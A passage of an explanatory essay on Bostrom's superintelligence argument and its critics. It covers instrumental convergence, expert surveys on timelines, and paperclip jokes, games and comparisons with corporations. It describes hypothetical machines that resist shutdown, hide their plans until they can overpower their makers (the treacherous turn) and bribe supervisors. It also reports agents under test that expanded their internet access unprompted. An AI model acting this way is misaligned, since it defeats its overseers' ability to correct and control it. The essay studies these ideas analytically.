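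Bostrom shares Pinker's premise that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which Pinker repeated in his 2018 book. Bostrom made the same complaint about projection in a 2012 paper, two years before Pinker did. The paper borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines. Their covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

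Pinker considers two ways a machine might become dangerous. The first is that evolution gave it a lust for power, which he rules out because engineers design machines. The second is that an evil genius builds an army of robots, which he thinks is very unlikely because the villain would need a brilliant team that never leaked, quarrelled or made a mistake. He does not discuss instrumental convergence, in which a machine seeks power because power is useful for reaching some other goal.

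Bostrom's best example of this is filling in a tax return, which has nothing to do with dominance. Most people do it because it saves them trouble, and nobody would say that they have a drive to. He was objecting to the word "drives", which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had used for the shared goals. Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that would be dangerous without special precautions, and it defines drives as tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. The word makes Pinker's reading easier to understand, because it sounds like hunger or lust.

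Two popular books included the step that Pinker left out. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, wrote *The Technological Singularity* (2015) as an introduction for a broad audience. According to *What it would mean if ordinary human intelligence were enhanced*, Penguin Random House's description of the book, he wanted to explore a range of scenarios rather than make predictions. He explains that almost any agent can benefit from more resources, because even one with no direct use for them can use them to protect itself, which is prudence rather than ambition.

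Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) answers the alpha-male objection. In *Friendly AI*, an extract from the book, Tegmark (2017) asks whether it is a mistake to expect such traits in machines that people design. He then describes a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf. The robot has a reason to avoid bombs, because it will save no more sheep if it runs into one. It also has a reason to explore, because there may be a shorter path to the pasture. While exploring, it may find a potion that makes it run faster and a gun for shooting the wolf.

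By the end of Tegmark's example, a robot with an entirely kind goal is protecting itself, studying its surroundings and collecting weapons. The example works better than paperclips in one respect, because nobody can blame the result on a silly goal. Tegmark credits both Omohundro and Bostrom, and extends the point to a machine whose only goal is to play the board game Go and which turns the solar system into a computer. This counts as a serious argument under the labels used in this report.

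Tegmark also disagrees with Bostrom about whether a machine would keep its goals. He notes that children outgrow *Teletubbies*, and that people use birth control even though their genes gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce. He imagines an AI that encourages compassion and church attendance to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and then discovers that there are no souls. Bostrom mentions a partial answer in a footnote to his paper, in which an agent that revises its picture of the world translates its old goal into new terms. But it is hard to see how anyone would translate a goal about souls after learning that there are none.

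Tegmark says less in this part of the book about how the machine would win. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, so a superintelligence is by definition better at accomplishing its goals than we are at ours, and will prevail. He invites readers to test this by playing against a chess program. But chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a machine on a company's server starts with almost nothing, and the people it has to beat control the server. Bostrom's superpowers and treacherous turn are an attempt to explain how a machine could overcome that disadvantage, which Tegmark's definition doesn't explain.

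### Hawkins's map

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a brain research company, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence brings no such goals. He thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the human brain, learns a model of the world that works like a map. People can use a map to do good or harm, but it has no goals of its own. Wants and fears, in his view, come from older parts of the brain. *A new theory of intelligence*, Chace's review of the book, quotes Hawkins's conclusion that machines "will not care at all if they are shut down, disassembled, or scrapped" unless people deliberately give them such emotions.

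Hawkins does describe the opposing argument, which he calls the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. The machine treats our request to stop as an obstacle to finishing what we first asked it to do. He then asks why anybody would design a machine that accepts the first request and ignores later ones. Nobody would, but his own description explains how a machine could behave this way without being designed to. A machine whose only goal is to fulfill the first request has a reason to resist the second.

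Chace answers him with Russell's point and adds that a machine with no goals at all would be rather useless. Hawkins seems to accept this, since he says nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. But once the robots want to build a base, a map is no longer a good comparison. An investigator who worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later used instrumental convergence to explain why AI agents under test at OpenAI had worked to improve their internet access without any specific use in mind.

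His advice to people also seems inconsistent with his confidence about machines. In one part of the book, he describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he favours this. But he does not seem to worry that an intelligent machine might thwart the motives its designers gave it in the same way.

Hawkins's better objection is that a machine could stop us from interfering only if it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport. Otherwise it would have to resort to something like nuclear blackmail, which people already guard against by requiring more than one person to launch a missile. Short versions of the paperclip story leave out Bostrom's answer, which is that the machine would wait, using persuasion, money and hacking to acquire what it lacked, and would not make threats while people still controlled everything it needed. Whether this is believable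 depends on how much cleverer than people the machine can become, and how quickly.

### Criticism of the steps

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the first step with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asked what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had predicted. But his results only partly support instrumental convergence, and a bias is much weaker than the relentless pursuit of resources in the paperclip story.

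Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, disputed how fast a machine could improve itself. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) restates Bostrom's argument as a short series of propositions, more carefully than most popular versions do. Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would determine the fate of the world, but challenges the claim that a machine could become that intelligent by improving itself.

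He starts from Bostrom's equation, which gives exponential growth if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stays the same. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise along with intelligence, because a system will probably make the easy improvements first. Some invented numbers show the difference, if the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself and recalcitrance starts at 10:

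intelligence 100: 100 ÷ 10 = 10 points a month

intelligence 200, recalcitrance unchanged: 200 ÷ 10 = 20 points a month

intelligence 200, recalcitrance doubled: 200 ÷ 20 = 10 points a month

In the last case, the machine keeps improving at a steady pace, and there is no intelligence explosion. Benthall says Bostrom never mentions this possibility, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's admission that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve.

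Benthall then asks how hard it would be for a machine to get better at prediction, which most of the superpowers require. He uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. Suppose a doctor thinks 10 percent of her patients have flu. Ninety percent of people with flu have a fever, and so do 18 percent of all her patients. If a patient has a fever, the chance of flu is 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.18, or 50 percent.

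The doctor could improve in four ways. She could do the sum more accurately, but only until it is exactly right. She could do it faster, up to the limit of her brain or her computer. She could start with a better estimate than 10 percent, but without new evidence she could find one only by luck. Or she could collect better data, but for that she has to examine patients. Benthall concludes that a machine cannot get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because it will soon need faster hardware and more data from outside.

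Bostrom's book already contains part of a reply, since his machine can buy or steal more computers, and the list of superpowers includes both methods. Benthall allows for this but answers that hardware and data may become harder to find as the machine uses up the easy sources, which would again slow it down.

A second reply is that a very high limit does little to help people. The doctor can do her sum exactly because it has only a few numbers. With millions of competing hypotheses, people and computers have to approximate, so both may be able to improve a great deal before they reach the limit.

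Benthall says twice in the paper that his argument against Bostrom is not decisive, although he calls it a refutation in the subtitle. He expects that, if he is right about recalcitrance, many intelligent systems will compete for computing power and data, with no single system in control. None would then have a decisive strategic advantage, but they would still have reasons to seek resources. He therefore suggests that the people who regulate computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than those who design its algorithms.

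## The dates and probabilities attributed to Bostrom

Bostrom never gives a year in which a machine will reach roughly human ability. That question is separate from the one Benthall disputed, which was how fast a machine could improve afterward. In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near, or that anybody can date one precisely. He thinks one is "somewhat likely" this century. Reporters, reviewers and critics have often attributed more definite claims to him.

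### What the book forecasts

In the first chapter of Superintelligence, Bostrom points out that forecasters have expected human-level machines since the 1940s, often about twenty years ahead, and that the expected date has moved a year later with each year that passes. He thinks twenty years appeals to forecasters because it is close enough to attract attention and distant enough to leave room for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He adds that it may also be about as long as a forecaster's career has left, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong.

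Bostrom does not conclude that human-level AI must be far away. Someone trying to copy a human brain would probably copy an insect's brain first, which would show roughly how much work remained. AI researchers may get no such warning, and could seem completely lost until an unexpected breakthrough shows that they were nearly there.

He thinks so partly because of chess. Experts in the 1950s supposed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play it well, but a fairly simple special-purpose program turned out to be enough. Bostrom is tempted to speculate that general reasoning might also have a surprisingly simple solution.

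Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, built his popular book *The Master Algorithm* (2015) around a bolder version of that idea. He proposes that a single algorithm, "if it exists", could derive all knowledge from data. Like Bostrom, he describes what would follow from a discovery without knowing when anyone will make it. Bill Gates recommended the book together with *Superintelligence*, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates* (2016).

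One of the few guesses with a date in *Superintelligence* concerns the board game Go. Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year, and wrote that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. The estimate was still in the 2016 paperback. In March of that year, sooner than Bostrom had expected, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

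Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably already have matched the rest of human intelligence, or be "a very short step" from doing so. In *Book Review* (2026), a blogger who checked the book against today's language models considers this a mistake, arguing that computers can now mostly interpret language, yet this has not led to general intelligence or sped up art and science.

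This is a reasonable test, but I would not count the claim as clearly wrong. Bostrom is explaining what researchers often thought at the time, although he does not object to it. Language models have also since written software and proved theorems, so people can still argue about how short the step was.

### "Probably wrong"

Bostrom says in the preface to *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and that he has probably missed considerations important enough to invalidate some or all of his conclusions. He apologizes for how often he writes "might", "possibly" and "it seems", but says he placed each one carefully.

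Bostrom says he isn't simply being modest about the book, because he thinks the alternative views are substantially worse, including the common view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. In the same preface, he calls the problem quite possibly the most important and most daunting humanity has ever faced, so readers who come away alarmed have not misread him.

Most of the talk of doom comes from Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?" Under its first heading, Bostrom asks whether existential catastrophe is the default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and he leans towards yes. The question concerns what happens after an explosion begins, so someone could accept the whole chapter and still think that no explosion will happen for two hundred years.

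### The survey

The dates people attribute to Bostrom mostly come from a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that it would exist, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The years below are medians among respondents who named a year.

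| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
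| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined figure of 2040 depends heavily on one group. People who had gone to Oxford to discuss building general AI supplied 42 percent of the replies, and their median was 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom describe the Oxford group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence, so its members were unlikely to be typical.

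The low response rate is another problem. In their invitation, Müller and Bostrom told researchers that the results would reflect the field's actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but fewer than a third replied. They also said that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence*, and a researcher who thought the subject silly may well have deleted the invitation.

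Another 28 people ticked "never" when asked what year the chance would reach 90 percent, and the averages exclude them. Counting "never" as a very late date would make the 2075 figure somewhat later.

Earlier polls of different groups had produced quite different answers. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never".

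Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass humans in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of this happening within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent.

Asked about the long-run effect on humanity, respondents gave an average probability of 18 percent to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13 percent to "on balance bad". The claim that experts see a one-in-three chance of a bad outcome comes from adding these figures, which gives 31 percent. The most cited authors gave catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent.

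The 18 percent also assumes that the machine exists. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of such a machine by 2040, and an 18 percent chance that it would prove catastrophic, has to multiply them:

0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09

The chance of getting the machine by 2040 and eventually suffering a catastrophe because of it is 9 percent. That is still frightening, but it is half the 18 percent that a headline gives when it leaves out the assumption that the machine will be built.

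### Later than the experts, and faster

Bostrom, who is often cited for early dates, thought the surveyed experts were too confident that human-level AI would come this century. In the book, he writes that their median estimates do not put enough probability on later dates, and that a 10 percent chance of no human-level AI by 2075, "or even 2100", seems too low.

Bostrom thought it more likely than the experts did that superintelligence would arrive soon after human-level AI. He compared human level to a railway station that the train will probably pass without slowing down. He also thought an extremely good or extremely bad result was more likely than they did, but he put no percentages on either judgment.

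At the start of chapter 4, Bostrom again distinguishes date from speed. He says a person could expect human-level machines to take a very long time, or have no idea when they will come, and still be confident that progress beyond that level will be very rapid. He made much the same point in a 2003 paper, where he wrote that human-level AI might take quite a while but that the last stage could be "a matter of days rather than years".

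Bostrom's argument depends much more on a fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence than on an early date. If human-level AI arrived in 2090 and superintelligence a week later, people could do little in that week except rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. A forecast of human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2075 leaves forty years to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one safety measure after another, even though it sounds more alarming.

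Bostrom admits that history offers no support for a transition this fast. The farming and industrial revolutions took decades or centuries, and no comparable change has happened in hours or days "outside myth and religion". He still calls a slow transition improbable, based on the arguments about recalcitrance that Benthall disputed.

Bostrom's case for starting safety work decades early also holds if human-level AI arrives late. If the work takes fifty years, it would have to start by 2025 to be finished by 2075. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) defends a similar case against critics, although it predicts a later arrival than AI scientists tend to.

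### How forecasts lose their conditions

In his review for Reason, Ronald Bailey makes a small slip that changes the survey's finding, reporting the probabilities researchers gave as shares of researchers. He writes that about 10 percent of AI researchers believe human-level AI will arrive in the next ten years, and that 50 percent think it will come by the middle of the century.

If every respondent had given a 10 percent chance that a machine could do most people's jobs by 2022, the survey would have reported 2022 as the 10 percent year. Yet each respondent would have thought there was a 90 percent chance that no machine could do so by then. The lack of such a machine in 2022 therefore did not show that the respondents were wrong.

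Bailey's sentence about the middle of the century is more accurate. If the median 50 percent year is 2040, then about half of those who named a year thought the machine had at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The conversion happens to work for the 50 percent year but not for the 10 percent year.

He accurately summarizes Bostrom as arguing that AI will probably destroy us *if* we fail to control it, which keeps the most important condition in the argument.

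The headline of Miles's 2014 interview with Bostrom, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, implies a deadline that Bostrom doesn't give in the interview. The closest he comes is when he discusses what people could do "presuming superintelligence doesn't happen until the second half of the century". The headline is not exactly false, since he thought superintelligence was somewhat likely this century and could be fatal. But it combines those two claims into a deadline and omits the condition that nobody solves the control problem first.

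BioEdge, a bioethics news site, opens another item by asking whether readers will live long enough to be enslaved by superintelligent AI, and reports that Bostrom has often made headlines by predicting that they might. This is partly fair, since in the 2003 paper he saw no good reason to dismiss the chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive. But the slavery is a caricature, because the kind of machine he describes would have little use for human slaves and might need only their atoms.

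BioEdge then quotes the passage in which Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. "We have little idea when the detonation will occur," he writes, though he thinks he can hear a faint ticking. The quotation is an odd one to put under a prediction, because Bostrom is saying how little we know about the timing. The *Guardian* used only the image of children with a bomb, in one of the headlines that annoyed the AI researcher Oren Etzioni.

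Bostrom's image of a ticking bomb is partly to blame for the dates attributed to him, because readers expect a ticking bomb to go off soon. A different comparison could have made it easier to remember that he had no date in mind.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, decided to check the forecasts himself. In MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he traced the frightening headlines largely to Bostrom and complained about the surveys behind the book. He then asked fellows of the main American AI association when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent:

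- in the next 10 years: 0 percent
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- never: 25 percent

Etzioni took this as evidence against Bostrom, and 92.5 percent did say "more than 25 years" or "never". But 75 percent of all respondents expected superintelligence to arrive at some point.

The two surveys hardly differ on dates. The option "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 survey meant after 2041. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI, and superintelligence would come later still. Most of them would presumably have chosen Etzioni's option. Bostrom quite possibly would have too, since he thought the experts' dates were too early.

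That answer also covers a very wide range, from people who expect superintelligence in 2045 to people who expect it in the year 3000, and it does not show how likely anyone thinks it is. A quarter of respondents, however, answered "never", while in the earlier survey only 4 percent said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50 percent. The questions were different, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but Etzioni still seems to have reached more people who reject the idea altogether.

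Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They denied that the survey supported his conclusion. They also said that the book was influential because it explained why superintelligence could be dangerous, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation.

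I think they were right that a survey of arrival dates can't test the claim that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction. Etzioni's title is about the experts' view of the threat, but the four options in his survey cover only the timing.

His complaint about Bostrom's evidence was fair, though Bostrom had largely made it already. Bostrom listed the small samples, the selection biases and the unreliability of such opinions, and wrote that the surveys allowed no strong conclusion. He drew only the weak conclusion that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and might come considerably sooner or much later. A stronger criticism would have addressed the speed of the transition, because Bostrom disagreed with the experts he had surveyed about it and his argument depends on his being right.

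### Whether to build it

In 2003, Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible," and he has never argued that people should give up on it. His advice depended on the order in which dangerous technologies would arrive. He assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will eventually build it, so people will have to face its risks in any case. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology and goes well, it can protect them from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both.

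Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Say that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of destroying humanity and superintelligence 20 percent, and that a friendly superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology:

superintelligence first: 20 percent

nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28 percent

Hurrying looks sensible here because delay does nothing to make superintelligence safer. Suppose instead that people use the extra years for research, which brings its risk down to 5 percent:

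nanotechnology first, with research: 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

Now waiting is better, but that depends on how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe and on whether anybody uses the time to work on safety.

By 2014 Bostrom considered the problem extremely hard. He told Miles that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone building superintelligence until it knew how to do so safely, and then perhaps wait another generation or two in case it had overlooked a flaw. After that it should "do it — and reap immense benefit". He did not think a pause was possible, and he expected attempts to slow computer science as a whole to fail because there was too much money in it. He asked for more people to work on control, and guessed that about six were doing so full time.

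This is a change from "as soon as possible", and a summary based on only the paper or only the interview would miss it. But in both, Bostrom wanted people to build superintelligence. A writer who presents him as an enemy of AI leaves out the second half of his advice, in which people build it and enjoy it.

In his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give people's lives meaning if superintelligence went well and their work was no longer needed. He has also said that every plausible path to a really great future seems to involve machine superintelligence at some point.

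## Paperclips as a joke and as a picture of corporations

Many people know about the paperclips and nothing else in Bostrom's book. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023), complained about this in a 2023 interview. He thought talk of superintelligence had badly distracted policymakers from practical problems. People who had barely heard of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas) had heard about the paperclips and asked him whether he really thought that scenario was likely.

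Nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, but that doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which applies to almost any goal. LessWrong's old wiki explains that paperclips suit the example partly because such a machine is unlikely, and also because they seem harmless and stir up no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

The same qualities make the example funny. A machine that uses up the universe to make paperclips sounds like a comedy sketch, while Chivers's machine that ends cancer by launching nuclear missiles is grim because people care about cancer.

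Microsoft had also made paperclips comic before Bostrom used them. From 1997, its Office software included Clippy, a cartoon paperclip with eyes that interrupted people to offer unwanted help. Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't mention Clippy, but his readers soon made the connection. The wiki lists a Facebook page where "Clippius Maximus" comments on current events. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen parodied the way Clippy introduced itself in the title of a short story about an AI that rapidly becomes powerful, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*.

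Clippy annoyed people by guessing badly what they wanted. That makes it a misleading picture of Bostrom's machine, which could guess perfectly and still not act on it. Another joke on the wiki's list is closer to his argument. Somebody on LessWrong posts as a paperclip maximizer that would have good reason to be polite, because it hasn't yet had its intelligence explosion and so has to talk to humans.

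### What is left when the paperclips are removed

Some writers open with the joke and then explain it. Angela Chen begins her *Chronicle of Higher Education* article, which CSER reposted, by warning that our demise may come from a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips." Alone, the joke shows that the machine need not be evil, but not why pursuing paper clips would kill anyone. Chen then reports that Bostrom's serious purpose was to show that people wrongly imagine such machines as very clever "math nerds", and explains why the machine would make itself smarter.

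The joke in Fourmilab's review of *Superintelligence* includes a little more of the argument. The universe becomes paperclips because the factory manager "didn't hire a philosopher" to work out where the machine's final goal would lead. The reviewer then jokes that readers should worry if they see a void in a galaxy with the spectrum of paperclips. Without the paperclips, the joke would still be a warning about final goals, but it makes the problem sound like one a careful manager could have avoided.

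Tom Ough spends two sentences on the paperclips in his popular book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), and he doesn't treat them as a joke. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his chapter on Bostrom, the factory's machine improves itself "in service of its goal". A reader could infer from this that a machine may seek more intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. But the passage falls short of a serious argument because it doesn't suggest that machines with other goals would do the same.

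Know Your Meme, a website that catalogues internet jokes, explains the paperclip maximizer better than many books do. It gives instrumental convergence as the reason the machine would use up all resources, and it quotes Bostrom on why the machine would prefer a world without people. It cites his 2003 paper for the quotation, but the quotation isn't in that paper and comes from his 2014 interview with Miles.

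### Universal Paperclips

The most elaborate joke about the paperclips is *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz of New York University released on 9 October 2017. He had often read LessWrong, where the paperclip maximizer was a familiar example. He planned to spend a weekend on the game to teach himself JavaScript, but it took him nine months. About 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it.

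The player is the AI and starts with a single button that makes one paperclip per click. Selling the paperclips pays for marketing and for machines that make more. Growth keeps levelling off until the player puts money, materials or computing time into the next breakthrough. Later the AI invests in the stock market, buys out its competitors and gives its human supervisors hundreds of millions in cash to keep them happy. It then releases a fleet of "hypnodrones", takes the Earth apart, and sends self-copying probes to do the same to the rest of the universe.

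The game illustrates instrumental convergence especially well. Players come to want money, computing power and a monopoly without being told to, because these make the paperclip count rise faster. The gifts and the drones reproduce the treacherous turn, since the AI keeps its supervisors content until it no longer needs their consent. Yudkowsky thought this part was probably right, and pointed out that the game has no long war with the humans because the AI is too smart to start one.

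*Universal Paperclips* is less faithful to Bostrom's intelligence explosion, because progress stalls whenever the easy improvements run out, much as Benthall expected. Even so, players can feel how quickly repeated doubling gets out of hand. The universe yields about 3 × 10⁵⁵ paperclips. Starting from one:

log₂(3 × 10⁵⁵) ≈ 184 doublings

If the total doubled every minute, the whole process would take just over three hours.

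Lantz also added a danger that short versions of the story leave out. Some probes abandon the goal of making paperclips and become "Drifters", which grow numerous enough to threaten the AI. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to preserve its final goal, and the Drifters show what could happen if it failed to do this in its copies. At the end, the player can dismantle the remaining probes, drones and factories to make the last few paperclips, so the ending combines the factories in Bostrom's 2003 version with the paperclips in his 2014 version.

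Lantz also connects the game to the orthogonality thesis, saying that playing an addictive game lets people experience being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal." The comparison is helpful, but a player who stays up late making paperclips still cares about other things and eventually stops. People can also play without noticing the argument. Emanuel Maiberg, who reviewed the game for *Vice*'s Motherboard, was embarrassed by how much he enjoyed it and couldn't work out what Lantz was trying to say.

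### Companies as slow AIs

In the first part of *Universal Paperclips*, the AI advertises, invests and crushes its rivals like an aggressive company. Two months after the game came out, the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross both argued that real companies already behave like the AIs that technologists fear. Boing Boing (2017) noted the similarity between their arguments within days.

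Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI does what every technology start-up would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors. In his view, Silicon Valley has unconsciously "created a devil in their own image". The essay never mentions paperclips or Bostrom, but later writers have treated it as a reply to Bostrom. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) sets it against the paperclip maximizer and jokes that "it's paperclips all the way down".

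Stross (2017) applied the paperclip maximizer to corporations. In a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, he called companies "very old, very slow AIs" and joked that people had invented AI by 1844, when Britain set up a register of companies. In his account, a company is artificial, the law treats it as a person, and it pursues its own goals while its employees come and go like cells in a body. He described Musk's companies as maximizers of batteries, rocket payloads and solar panels.

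The analogy, which combines points from both writers, runs as follows.

| | Bostrom's machine | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Paperclips | Electric cars, beer, life insurance |
| What it needs whatever its goal | Resources, computing power, survival | Revenue, or it goes bankrupt or a rival buys it |
| Why it harms people | It uses what they depend on | Pollution, road deaths and bad loans are side effects of growth |
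| How it escapes control | It hides its plans, then overpowers its makers | It lobbies, bribes and moves faster than the law |
| How it outlasts its parts | It copies itself | It replaces staff, including chief executives |

The second row is the strongest because Stross uses the term "instrumental convergence" and explains it properly, which few popular writers do. A brewery and an insurer have different goals, but both need money to achieve them. Stross is less careful when he describes revenue as the hidden paperclip goal that all companies share, because in Bostrom's story paperclips are the final goal and money would be an instrumental one.

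He also describes a paperclip maximizer as having "no ability to vary its goal". Bostrom's machine might well be able to rewrite its goal, but it has no reason to.

### Where the comparison fails

Bostrom had already rejected part of this comparison in the 2003 paper that introduced his paperclips. He wrote that corporations and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'" and do many things worse than one person. You cannot, for example, have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

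Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* is more precise about how the two differ. Companies outperform individuals on work that they can divide among many people. A hundred translators can finish a hundred manuals in the time one translator needs for one. On work that doesn't divide well, a company is at best about as good as a very capable person. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov beat some 50,000 people at chess when they voted on each move over the internet.

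AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which excel in speed, in quality of thought, or as a collective. Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

A company also consists of people and sells to people. Its staff can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. If it killed its customers, it would have no revenue. The AI in *Universal Paperclips* no longer has to sell anything once it releases its drones, so it loses this reason to keep people alive.

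Chiang admits that companies are run by people who can presumably stop and ask whether they are doing the right thing. He argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for it. That may be true, but a director still has a conscience even if she ignores it, and new laws or a public scandal can change what she does.

Stross cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million deaths a year from car accidents, which he blames on a whole system of car makers, oil companies and road builders. But he also points out that regulation sometimes works, as when it gave cars seat belts and crumple zones. He worries mainly that regulators often come from the industries they oversee and that they can be very slow. Uber had been operating for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

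Stross adds that true AIs would be even harder to govern by law, because they would change too fast. This supports Bostrom's concern about speed, although Stross dismisses the idea of self-improving superintelligence as a kind of religion. He also concedes that companies have several goals at once, including the wishes of whoever runs them, whereas a paperclip maximizer has only one.

Chiang says people could just as easily imagine a superintelligence as a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems, but he doesn't explain why it wouldn't seek more computers. Bostrom's machine for the Riemann hypothesis is much like this mathematician. It has no competitors to destroy and no market to corner, so it is hard to explain as a stand-in for capitalism.

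He also expects a superintelligent machine to realize that covering the planet with strawberries isn't in its own interest. Pinker makes the same objection, and Bostrom's answer to it applies here too.

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent machines would be alike in some ways, because both pursue a goal relentlessly while ignoring most of what people value, but he didn't think the resemblance made the machines less dangerous. He compared it to the resemblance between a fusion plant and a star, which exists because the same physics drives both, not because engineers are afraid of stars.

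Alexander also observed that both a corporation and a paperclip maximizer would know that people have complicated values. This may be the most useful part of the analogy, because readers who can't imagine a machine that understands people and harms them anyway can think of a tobacco company, whose staff knew that cigarettes harmed smokers and kept selling them.

### Using the paperclips to change the subject

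Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, made a related argument in *WTF?* (2017), a book about technology and the economy. *Maximizing paper clips* (Loukides, 2019) summarizes it and combines it with Stross's. O'Reilly's image comes from *The Terminator*, not from Bostrom. He thinks we are already in a "Skynet moment", named after the film's hostile computer network, because automated financial systems pursue short-term profit and the people who once controlled them no longer do. In his view, these systems are more dangerous when they work as intended than when software causes a market crash by accident.

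Loukides shares this view and is frustrated with Bostrom. He argues that worrying about a far-off machine diverts attention from companies that are "already maximizing their own paper clips" and overheating the planet. He concludes that if people bring these companies under control, they will "inevitably develop the tools" to manage dangerous machines later.

Some of those tools, such as independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, might help in an AI laboratory as well as in a bank. But "inevitably" is too strong. Regulators usually learn from disasters, and they tightened the rules for cars over decades while people kept dying in them. Bostrom worries about a machine that behaves well until it is too late to write new rules. Loukides also says that the companies "aren't intelligent by any standard", so they are a poor test of methods for controlling something cleverer than people.

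Loukides declines to discuss Bostrom's premises rather than rejecting them. In his summary of the paperclip story, the machine might decide humans were inessential, but he doesn't explain how it would become powerful enough for this to matter. The analogy to corporations has remained popular in this form. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), a blog post about AI and education, credits Stross with permanently changing how its author thinks about companies.

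### Harari's Napoleon

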